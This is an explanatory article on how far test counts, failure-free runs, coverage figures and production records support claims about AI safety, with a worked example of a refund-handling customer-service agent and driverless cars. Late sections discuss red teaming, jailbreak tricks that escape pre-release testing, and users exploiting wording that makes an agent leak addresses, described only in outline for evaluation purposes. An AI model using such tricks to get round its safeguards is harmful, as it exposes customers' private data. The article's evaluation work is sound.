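# What Test Counts and Production Use Show About the Safety of AI Systems

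## What does a company claim when it cites test counts or production use?

Buyers, regulators and the public often ask companies for evidence that an AI system is safe, and companies usually cite one of two kinds of number. One is a test count, the number of tests the system passed before release. The other is a record of production use, or operation with real users, such as the number of people served, miles driven or hours run without serious harm. Companies cite both kinds for chatbots, driverless cars, medical software and policing tools.

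Test counts and production use both provide some evidence about a system's safety, but how much depends on details that the headline figure leaves out. No settled convention obliges a company to supply those details, so for now readers have to know what to ask. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance for testing language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. In the notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

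### The basic terms

Suppose a vendor sells retailers a customer-service agent built on a language model. The agent chats with shoppers, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The vendor advertises that the agent passed 10,000 tests. Much of the vocabulary for examining that claim is older than language models. Musa and Ackerman used several of its terms in nearly their present sense in *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989).

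- A *failure* is an outcome that breaks a stated requirement. Example: the agent refunds $80 on an order that the retailer's policy excludes from refunds.
- The *failure rate* is the share of uses in which a failure occurs or, for a machine that runs continuously, the number of failures per hour or mile. Example: 5 conversations in every 1,000 go wrong, a rate of 0.5%.
- The *operational profile* is the mix of situations the system meets in real use, with how often each occurs. Example: 60% of shoppers ask where a parcel is, 25% want a refund, 1% are trying to trick the agent, and the rest want something else.
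- *Production use* is operation with real users, as opposed to tests before release. Example: a shopper whose parcel is missing opens the chat window on the retailer's site.
- A *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Example: a script looks in the payments database after each test to see whether the agent refunded the right amount.

A failure exists only relative to a requirement, so somebody has to write the requirement down. Musa and Ackerman wanted engineers to specify the significant failures and the operational profile before measuring anything. They also explained that a test count is always a sample because, for all but trivial programs, there are many orders of magnitude more possible combinations of inputs than anybody could try.

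### Six questions to put to the claim

A vendor's claim that its system "passed 10,000 tests" is incomplete unless the vendor also states what counts as a failure, who or what detected failures, how it chose the cases, which version it tested, how many cases there were, and what use the claim is meant to cover. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly hold in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only with a failure definition, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

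**What counts as a failure?** If the tests check only that the agent's reply is polite and on topic, a wrong refund passes. The choice can move the numbers a great deal. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each through four language models of different sizes, and had a judge model label every output. For one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, counting only harmful text gave 1,262 failures per 100,000 uses. Adding the cases where the model answered a request it should have refused brought the count to 1,715, and adding incoherent text brought it to 7,821. The outputs were the same each time. The comparison with another model, Gemma 3N E4B, shifted too: Gemma had about 4 times as many failures on the narrowest definition, 11 times as many on the middle one and 2.5 times as many on the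 broadest. (The prompts all concerned safety and security risks, so nobody should read these as failure rates for ordinary traffic.)

It is harder to classify cases where the system declines to act. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the matter to a person, but a retailer that bought the agent to save on staff might call this a failure. A vendor can defend either choice if it says which one it made.

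**Who or what detected failures?** *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes three kinds of grader: code, language models and people. Grading by code is cheap and repeatable, but it rejects valid answers that the code's author did not foresee. Language models can grade open-ended answers but need to be calibrated against human graders. Human graders are the most trusted and the slowest. With 10,000 tests to grade, the vendor probably used code and models for nearly all of them.

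What a grader checks matters as much as what kind of grader it is. If the agent writes "your refund is on its way" but never issues the refund, a grader that reads only the conversation will pass it, while one that checks the payments system will not. Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed faulty grading and ambiguous tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software setup. Those grading errors counted good answers as bad. A company has more reason to look for errors of that kind, which lower its score, than for failures its grader let through. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends checking automated scores against human judgement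 on a representative sample. The vendor should be able to say how often the two agreed.

**How did the vendor choose the cases?** Musa and Ackerman proposed drawing test cases in proportion to how often each kind of input occurs in use (the operational profile), so that the failure rate in testing resembles the rate in use. Vendors depart from this, sometimes for good reasons. Engineers who want to find faults quickly avoid repeating similar cases, which in Musa and Ackerman's worked example made the failure rate in testing twice the rate expected in operation. Tests that the vendor's own staff typed in tidy English, one question at a time, are likely to show a lower failure rate than the system will have in use.

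Anthropic describes regression suites, collections of tasks that an agent already handles, which developers rerun after each change to make sure nothing has broken. The pass rate on such a suite should be near 100%. If the vendor's 10,000 tests are a regression suite, the claim means that the agent still does what it did before. That is useful to know, but a shopper or retailer would take the claim to mean much more. A coverage figure, the share of some list of items that the tests exercised, also doesn't show how well the cases match real use.

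**Which version did the company test?** An agent consists of a model plus the software that gives it instructions, tools and records, and a test result applies to that combination. Pan and colleagues say that the evidence must come from the exact configuration in use, and that a change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow calls for retesting whatever it affects. Suppose the vendor ran its tests in March and switched to a newer model in May, and the retailer then cut its refund window from 30 days to 14. The March results don't show that the current agent would pass the same tests, and the tests that assume a 30-day window now have the wrong expected answers.

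**How many cases were there?** A vendor that says its agent "passed 10,000" tests has not disclosed how many the agent attempted. If it attempted 10,400, it failed nearly 4% of them. The figure may also include repeated attempts at the same task. Language models can answer the same input differently on different runs, so testers often repeat a task, and 10,000 tests may be 10,000 different situations or 100 situations tried 100 times each. Repetition also makes "passed" ambiguous. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 75% of them will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time, as Anthropic calculates, and at least once in three tries about 98% of the time. A vendor could report either figure as its pass rate. The failure rate also depends on whether the vendor counts messages or conversations. If 0.1% of messages contain a failure, about 1% of ten-message conversations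 will contain one.

The International Network's guidance says that a precise definition of what a test measures limits the claims the results can support. If a company tests an agent on ten thousand English-language questions about clothing orders, the count supports a claim about how the agent handles such questions. If a pharmacy chain then buys the agent and customers ask which medicines they can take together, the count has little bearing on those answers.

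All six questions also apply to a production claim, though the weak points differ. Suppose the vendor's next advertisement reads "two million shoppers served without a serious incident". This claim has the large advantage of resting on real cases, but failures are much harder to detect, because no grader checks most live conversations and a shopper whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund may simply give up. Musa and Ackerman suggested building usage meters into software and encouraging customers to report every failure, including minor ones. A reliable failure rate requires both the usage count and the failure reports. The agent's version may also have changed several times before the count reached two million.

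### Reliability and safety

Even complete answers to the six questions may show only that the agent is reliable, meaning that it seldom fails. Safety depends on how often it fails harmfully and how severe the harm is. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes separate definitions of the two from an international standard: a reliable system performs as required without failure for a given time under given conditions, and a safe one does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

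A system can be reliable without being safe. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in the safety of software-controlled systems, illustrated this in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM with a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but far more dangerous to fire in the mall. Leveson also described a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while polluting its surroundings. Similarly, if the retailer's rule is to refund anyone who supplies an order number, the customer-service agent can follow the rule perfectly and refund thieves with no failure on record. Tests compare behaviour with requirements, so they will not expose a bad requirement, and Leveson traces virtually all accidents involving software to bad requirements. That share is probably lower for language models, which can also break a sound instruction.

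Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles a million conversations a day and is 99.9% reliable, so it fails 1,000 times a day on average. If 990 of those failures are trivial, such as a delivery date that is off by a day, and in the other ten the agent gives a customer's home address to a stranger, it discloses 3,650 addresses a year. A rival agent that is 99% reliable would fail 10,000 times a day at the same volume, but it would be much safer if every failure were an unnecessary handover to a human employee.

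Higher reliability makes a system safer only if it removes the harmful failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) compares 99.9% reliability, or 1,000 failures per million queries, with 99.999%, or 10 failures. At the higher rate, all 10 of the agent's failures could still be disclosed addresses.

A common way to account for severity is to multiply it by the probability of a violation. Pan and colleagues define risk as roughly the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate their safety score for AI agents by subtracting the same product from 1, with severity running from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst. The score is useful, but very different agents can get the same result. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks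 scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the worst kind in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. For the same reason, a buyer should ask for the frequency and severity of violations separately.

### Why rare failures are the hard part

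The vendor's whole test programme covered 10,000 conversations. At a million conversations a day, the agent handles that many in a little over 14 minutes.

The agent discloses an address once in 100,000 conversations. A set of 10,000 representative tests would contain, on average, a tenth of one such disclosure, so the vendor most likely saw none. It could truthfully report that its tests found no privacy failures, release the agent, and have ten disclosures a day from launch.

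The gap is larger for widely used language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. They give two reasons why testing misses failures. First, the test cases may differ from what users send, which a company can partly fix by collecting more realistic cases, for example from a trial with a small group of users. Second, deployed models handle far more queries than were tested, so testing can miss rare failures even when the test cases perfectly represent real use. Some users also try repeatedly to break the system. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a trick for getting round a model's safeguards that fails in thousands of test attempts but works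 at least once in the first million attempts after release.

Whether a company can ignore a rare failure depends on how much harm it would do and how often the system is used. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too rare to measure practically by running the model and counting. At one in a billion, the customer-service agent would produce such an output about once in three years, while a model that answers a billion queries a day would produce about one a day.

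The vendor would need 100 times as many tests to match one day of the agent's use, and 36,500 times as many to match a year. A run of 10,000 tests with no failures can still put an upper limit, called a confidence bound, on the failure rate. If ten disclosed addresses a day would be a failure rate below that limit, they are compatible with a perfect score.

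## How much can a run of tests without a failure prove?

A run of tests without a failure makes high failure rates implausible. If the customer-service agent failed in one conversation out of ten, it would almost never pass 10,000 tests in a row. The confidence bound is the highest failure rate that remains plausible after such a run.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of conversations, and each test is an independent random draw from those conversations. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

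(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n tests would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures.

| Tests, all passed | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses a day |
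|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |

At a million conversations a day, the vendor's 10,000 passed tests are compatible with up to about 300 failures a day, so ten disclosed addresses are well below that bound. If the vendor signs up more retailers and the agent reaches 10 million conversations a day, the same test result is compatible with up to about 3,000 failures a day.

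The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The agent may fail far less often than 0.03% of the time, or never, and a run without a failure is consistent with all of these cases. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 10,000 tests 37% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass them all 90% of the time. The bound also depends on the confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln(0.01) is about −4.6.

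The rule has long been used in medicine, where doctors have to judge the risk of complications that have not yet occurred. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. Companies can apply the rule to AI tests at no cost. Kaur calculates that a clean result on AdvBench, a widely cited safety benchmark of 520 prompts, puts the harm rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) is a good model for reporting such results. Its system, which turns plain-language descriptions into engineering models, succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper reports a failure rate below about 0.5% for cases like those tested and does not extend it to arbitrary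 inputs.

The error bars that most evaluators print next to a benchmark score don't work for a perfect score. The usual formula takes the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the share of tests passed and n is the number of tests. When s is 1 the result is zero, so a vendor that applied the formula to its 10,000 tests would report a pass rate of 100% with no margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula also does badly on small benchmarks when scores are imperfect. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which both keep a sensible width when every answer is right.

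### When the run contains failures

The same reasoning covers a run with a few failures. After one failure in n tests, the bound is the failure rate at which a run of that length would contain at most one failure only 5% of the time. If failures are rare, the bound is x/n, where x is the expected number of failures in the run and solves e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05. The solution is about 4.7, so the bound is about 4.7/n. After two failures, the factor 1 + x becomes 1 + x + x²/2, and the bound is about 6.3/n.

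A vendor with one failure in 10,000 tests has an observed failure rate of 0.01% and can claim a rate below 0.047%. A vendor with no failures in 5,000 tests can claim only a rate below 0.06% (3/5,000). A buyer who prefers the vendor with no failures may therefore be choosing the one that tested less. The bound also moves closer to the observed rate as failures accumulate, from about 4.7 times that rate after one failure to about 1.7 times after ten.

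Vendors usually fix a failure and carry on testing. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that for safety-critical software the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only what it has done since the last fix, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Suppose the agent fails test 6,000, the vendor repairs it, and it passes the remaining 4,000. On Littlewood's rule the bound is 3/4,000, or 0.075%. Rerunning all 10,000 tests wouldn't lower the bound to 0.03%, because the developers have worked on one of those cases and the set is no longer a random sample.

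### One failure in a billion hours

For some systems, the required failure rate is so low that no test programme could confirm it. Butler and Finelli describe this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which covers software that controls systems such as aircraft and reactors. Engineers have traditionally required such systems to have a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

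Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a stricter example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see one failure with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system.

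They then examined the obvious ways out. One is to run the tests faster than real time. This works for a system that receives few inputs: if it gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little to speed up, and somebody or something also has to judge whether each output was right. (The customer-service agent is a much easier case than the flight computer. A vendor can run thousands of test conversations in parallel, and a million tests are affordable if the grading is cheap.)

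Another approach is to extrapolate from the debugging record. As engineers remove bugs, the failure rate falls, and a model fitted to the trend can predict when it will be low enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the rate low enough, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood reports similar diminishing returns for a command-and-control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing brought less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures. He also cites a study of large IBM systems, which found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in some 5,000 years of operation.

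Redundancy is the last possible way to avoid such long testing. If three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version failed once in a million inputs, independently of the others, the system would fail about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often versions fail together, and for a system this reliable, that takes as long as testing the whole system.

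Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit in 1993 by asking how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. According to Littlewood's summary, a system that has run for a given number of hours without a failure has only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without one. This result assumes no prior opinion about which failure rates are likely. More generally, after n passed tests, the chance of getting through m further uses without a failure is about n/(n + m). After 10,000 passed tests, the customer-service agent has an even chance of getting through 10,000 conversations without a failure, and about a 1% chance of getting through a first day of a million conversations. An assessor with good prior evidence about the system could justify a better forecast, but the extra confidence would come from that evidence, not from the test run.

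Testing can show whether a system meets more modest requirements. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, acts only when a reactor fault calls for it, so engineers express its reliability as a probability of failure per demand. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence requires about 4,600 failure-free demands for a probability of one failure in 1,000, and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size for Sizewell B.

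### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Driverless cars have the same difficulty because human drivers rarely cause a death in any given mile. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

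| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if the cars are in fact 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

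The third row assumes the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To detect an improvement in the death rate, the 100-car fleet would need about 500 years. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. They concluded that developers could not show safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale. Commercial fleets such as Waymo's can accumulate far more miles, but they do so after release, with the public on the road.

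Even a car that is safer than a human driver could fail the 275-million-mile test. A car with half the human death rate would have about a 22% chance of completing it without a death, and one ten times as safe as a human driver would fail about a quarter of the time. Some fields accept a lower standard of proof. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 0.7. Lowering the confidence level to 50% would therefore cut a manufacturer's required test mileage by more than three quarters.

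*The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) works out what happens when the test fleet kills somebody. It uses the 2016 death rate of 1.18 per 100 million miles, or about one death every 85 million miles.

| Deaths during testing | Multiplier | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 255 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 403 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 535 million |

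The first death adds 148 million miles to the programme, and the second adds another 132 million. These figures are slightly too low if the company extends the test only after a death. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of reaching 255 million miles without a death. It has a further 2.6% chance of having one death by then and no more before 403 million, so with one extension the chance of wrongly passing is 7.6%. A company that wants true 95% confidence has to decide in advance when it will stop testing and account for the extra chance of passing that each extension adds.

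Koopman and colleagues argue that inferring driverless cars' death rate from crashes or injuries, which are far more common than deaths, requires evidence that these cars have the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers. A car that avoids nearly every scrape in a car park but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at night would have very few crashes, but could still have a high death rate.

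### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three depends on four assumptions: the vendor drew the test cases from the operational profile, the cases are independent, the grader catches every failure, and the system doesn't change. If any of them is false, the true bound is usually higher than 3/n, and sometimes the tests don't establish a bound.

The first assumption fails if the tests leave out a kind of situation that occurs in use. Kaur points out that a run without failures on one mix of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under a different mix, unless there is some reason to connect the two. Even a representative sample gives only a loose bound for small groups. About 1% of the agent's shoppers are trying to trick it, so 10,000 representative tests contain about 100 such conversations. If the agent handles all of them properly, the upper bound on the failure rate for that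 group is 3/100, or 3%. A vendor worried about these shoppers would do better to test such conversations separately and in larger numbers.

If the vendor knows what share d of failures its grader catches, it can correct the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 3/(n × d), where n is the number of tests. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03% with a perfect grader, 0.06% with one that catches half of failures, and 0.3% with one that catches a tenth. Having the same model grade each output several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

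A change to the system resets the count of failure-free tests to zero, as a repair does, unless the vendor can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour in question.

### Ten thousand tests from a hundred templates

Vendors probably break the independence assumption more often than any other, because writing variants of the same test is the easiest way to get a large test count. A vendor might write 100 templates, such as a customer who wants a refund on some item after some number of days, and have a program fill in 100 versions of each. If the agent correctly handles a kettle returned after 12 days, it will probably handle a toaster returned after 14, so the second test adds little evidence.

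Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if variants of one template are as informative as separate tests, and 1 if every variant merely repeats the first. With m variants per template, n tests are worth roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 10,000 tests with m = 100:

| ρ | Effective number of tests | Approximate 95% bound | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses a day |
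|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% | 33,000 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 0.74 | 135 | 2.2% | 220,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 300,000 |

The value 0.74 comes from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of school arithmetic problems from templates. Qiu (2026) studied it in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Over repeated draws, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The usual 95% error bars stayed the same width, and with 10 templates they contained the true score only about half the time. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. Its full set of questions therefore provides about as much information as 130 independent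 ones, which widens the error bars on a score of 75% from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

A shared source doesn't always reduce the effective number of tests this much. Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from 12 software projects, where the typical correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.03. But with 100 tests per source, even that correlation would mean that 10,000 tests provide only about as much evidence as 2,500 independent ones.

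The formula is only a rough guide. Kaur warns that it approximates the spread of an average, and that the right method for rare failures is a model of how failures cluster, such as the beta-binomial. For ρ = 0.74, a beta-binomial model makes the vendor's tests worth about 270 independent ones instead of 135, still far fewer than 10,000. A more serious problem is that a run without failures can't show whether failures cluster, so it can't be used to estimate ρ. Qiu shows that ρ can be estimated from earlier results, with predictions close to the spread he later measured. But his data concern ordinary wrong answers, which are common, and disclosed addresses may cluster more or less than arithmetic mistakes do.

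Running the same test many times reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, but not the noise from the tester's choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two kinds of noise. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A claim about how an agent will treat future shoppers is of the second kind, which has wider error bars.

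Evaluators have known for some time how to correct for related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that error bars allowing for these relationships could be more than three times as wide as naive ones, which amounts to losing about eight-ninths of the sample. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses software to infer from the wording which questions are related when nobody has recorded it. But when Kaur reviewed nine safety documents from AI developers, only one harm rate came with exact numbers of both failures and tests, and none of the documents gave the information about related tests needed to calculate a proper bound.

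Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

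### Users who search for failures

These statistics assume that failures are accidents that occur at some rate in ordinary use, so they don't apply when users look for failures on purpose. Suppose one ordinary conversation in 10 million happens to contain wording that makes the agent reveal a customer's address. At a million conversations a day, that is one disclosure every ten days on average. Someone who discovers the wording can use it in every conversation and pass it on to others. The failure rate then depends on how many people know the wording and want to use it, which can't be estimated from a sample of ordinary conversations.

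To find weaknesses before such people do, companies hire testers to attack the system before release, a practice called red teaming. It is valuable for that purpose, but a count of unsuccessful attempts is a poor basis for a bound. A skilled tester learns from each attempt and adjusts the next, so Kaur counts a hundred linked attempts by one expert as a single trial. If 20 testers make 500 attempts each and none succeeds, the company has 20 trials, not 10,000. The 95% upper bound on a tester's chance of success is then about 14%, and it applies only to attackers with the same skills, time and access as the testers. The chance that someone succeeds also grows with the number of attackers. If each had only a 1% chance of finding a way through, at least one of a thousand working separately would almost certainly succeed.

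The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful search also depends on how good the search was. Kaur proposes checking this by having the testers try a model known to have the weakness. If they would succeed against a vulnerable model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time, one unsuccessful search cuts the odds that the model is vulnerable by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by a third. According to Kaur, developers often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

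A run of tests without a failure can prove much less if an AI agent keeps its progress between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse tests in which an agent starts at each stage of a dangerous multi-step task and never gets past it. For a task with four stages and ten unsuccessful tries at each, they calculate how many further attempts are possible before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to get past a stage in real use than it was in the tests. The tests cannot confirm this, and it would be false if a user were better than the testers at helping the agent.

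## Does high test coverage mean few hidden failures?

Vendors often report test coverage as well as test counts. Coverage is the share of items on a list, such as lines of code, road situations or conversation topics, that the tests have exercised. "Our tests cover 100% of refund scenarios" sounds stronger than "passed 10,000 tests" because it suggests that nothing is left to test.

High test coverage is weak evidence that few failures remain. Coverage measures how much of a chosen list of situations has been tested, so situations left off the list can't lower it. A situation also usually counts as covered after one test, even if the system would fail the next time. Low coverage is more informative because it points to untested situations.

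| Measure | Items on the list | What the list can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Lines or branches of a program | A rule that the developers forgot to program |
| Neuron coverage | Units inside a neural network | Whether the active units produce a correct answer |
| Combination coverage | Joint settings of a few chosen factors | A factor nobody chose, or a failure that needs many factors at once |
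| Scenario coverage | Kinds of road situation | A situation nobody described |
| Topic coverage | Subjects, skills or categories of risk | A subject users raise that the vendor did not expect |

### Lines of code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Suppose an AI agent's refund tool pays out if the purchase is less than 30 days old and the item is either unopened or faulty. A single test that ends in a refund may run every line. Full branch coverage also requires a test in which the tool refuses a refund.

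For aircraft software whose failure could be catastrophic, aviation standards require a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests do this for the refund rule:

| Under 30 days old | Unopened | Faulty | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
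| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The three conditions have eight possible combinations, so MC/DC halves the number of tests here. The reduction grows quickly as conditions are added. A rule with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

Now suppose the retailer doesn't refund sale items, but the developers forgot to program that rule. Statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC can all reach 100% while the tool refunds every sale item, because the missing rule has no code to measure.

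In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how well code coverage predicts fault detection. They assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, planted small artificial faults in the programs, and counted how many each set caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more faults, but much of the difference arose because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate. Stricter coverage measures predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. Planted faults may differ from programmers' real mistakes, so the exact correlations matter less than the effect of test-set size.

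Code coverage is even less useful for a language model. The model's code does much the same arithmetic whatever the user types, so testing it with just the word "hello" runs nearly all of that code. Whether an answer is right depends mostly on the billions of numbers the model learned in training.

### Neurons

"DeepXplore," a 2017 paper on a testing tool of the same name, proposed measuring test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is a small unit in a neural network that computes one number from its inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rose above a chosen threshold in at least one test.

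Early results were discouraging. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural, and pushed the networks towards particular answers.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran similar checks on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*, from BERT (2018) to a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly, then added slightly altered inputs, only some of which made the model give a wrong answer. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left one answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" flipped it. On average, the increases in neuron coverage from error-causing and harmless inputs differed by about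 0.3 percentage points. If coverage tracked errors, the error-causing inputs should have raised it much more. One measure counts neurons pushed outside the range they showed in training. For models built like today's chatbots, it rose by 22.1 points with the error-causing inputs and by 21.6 points with the harmless ones.

The choice of threshold made a much larger difference. The same kind of correctly answered inputs covered 97% of Llama 2's neurons at the lowest threshold, 60% at the middle one and 37% at the highest. For BERT, coverage at the lowest threshold was 100% before the researchers added any error-causing inputs. Another measure, based on how neurons vary together, fell when they added these inputs, so a tester could have raised the score by deleting the tests that exposed failures.

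The measures were better at detecting whether a set of tests was varied. Coverage rose as expected when inputs were more widely spread in 26 of 33 settings, and when categories were better balanced in 30 of 33. A vendor could therefore take a low figure as a sign that its 10,000 tests are near-copies of one another. But using coverage to guide the search for new tests increased the yield of error-causing inputs by less than 5%, and computing coverage takes a lot of computation for large models. Ren and colleagues also needed to inspect the models' internals, so outside testers can't use these measures on most commercial systems.

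### Combinations of factors

Testers who can't see inside a model can list features of its inputs instead. Suppose the vendor describes each conversation with 20 yes/no factors, such as whether the shopper is logged in, whether the item was on sale, and whether the shopper paid with a gift card. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20 factors, and each choice has eight possible settings, for a total of 9,120. The vendor has full three-way coverage if each of these 9,120 settings appears in at least one test.

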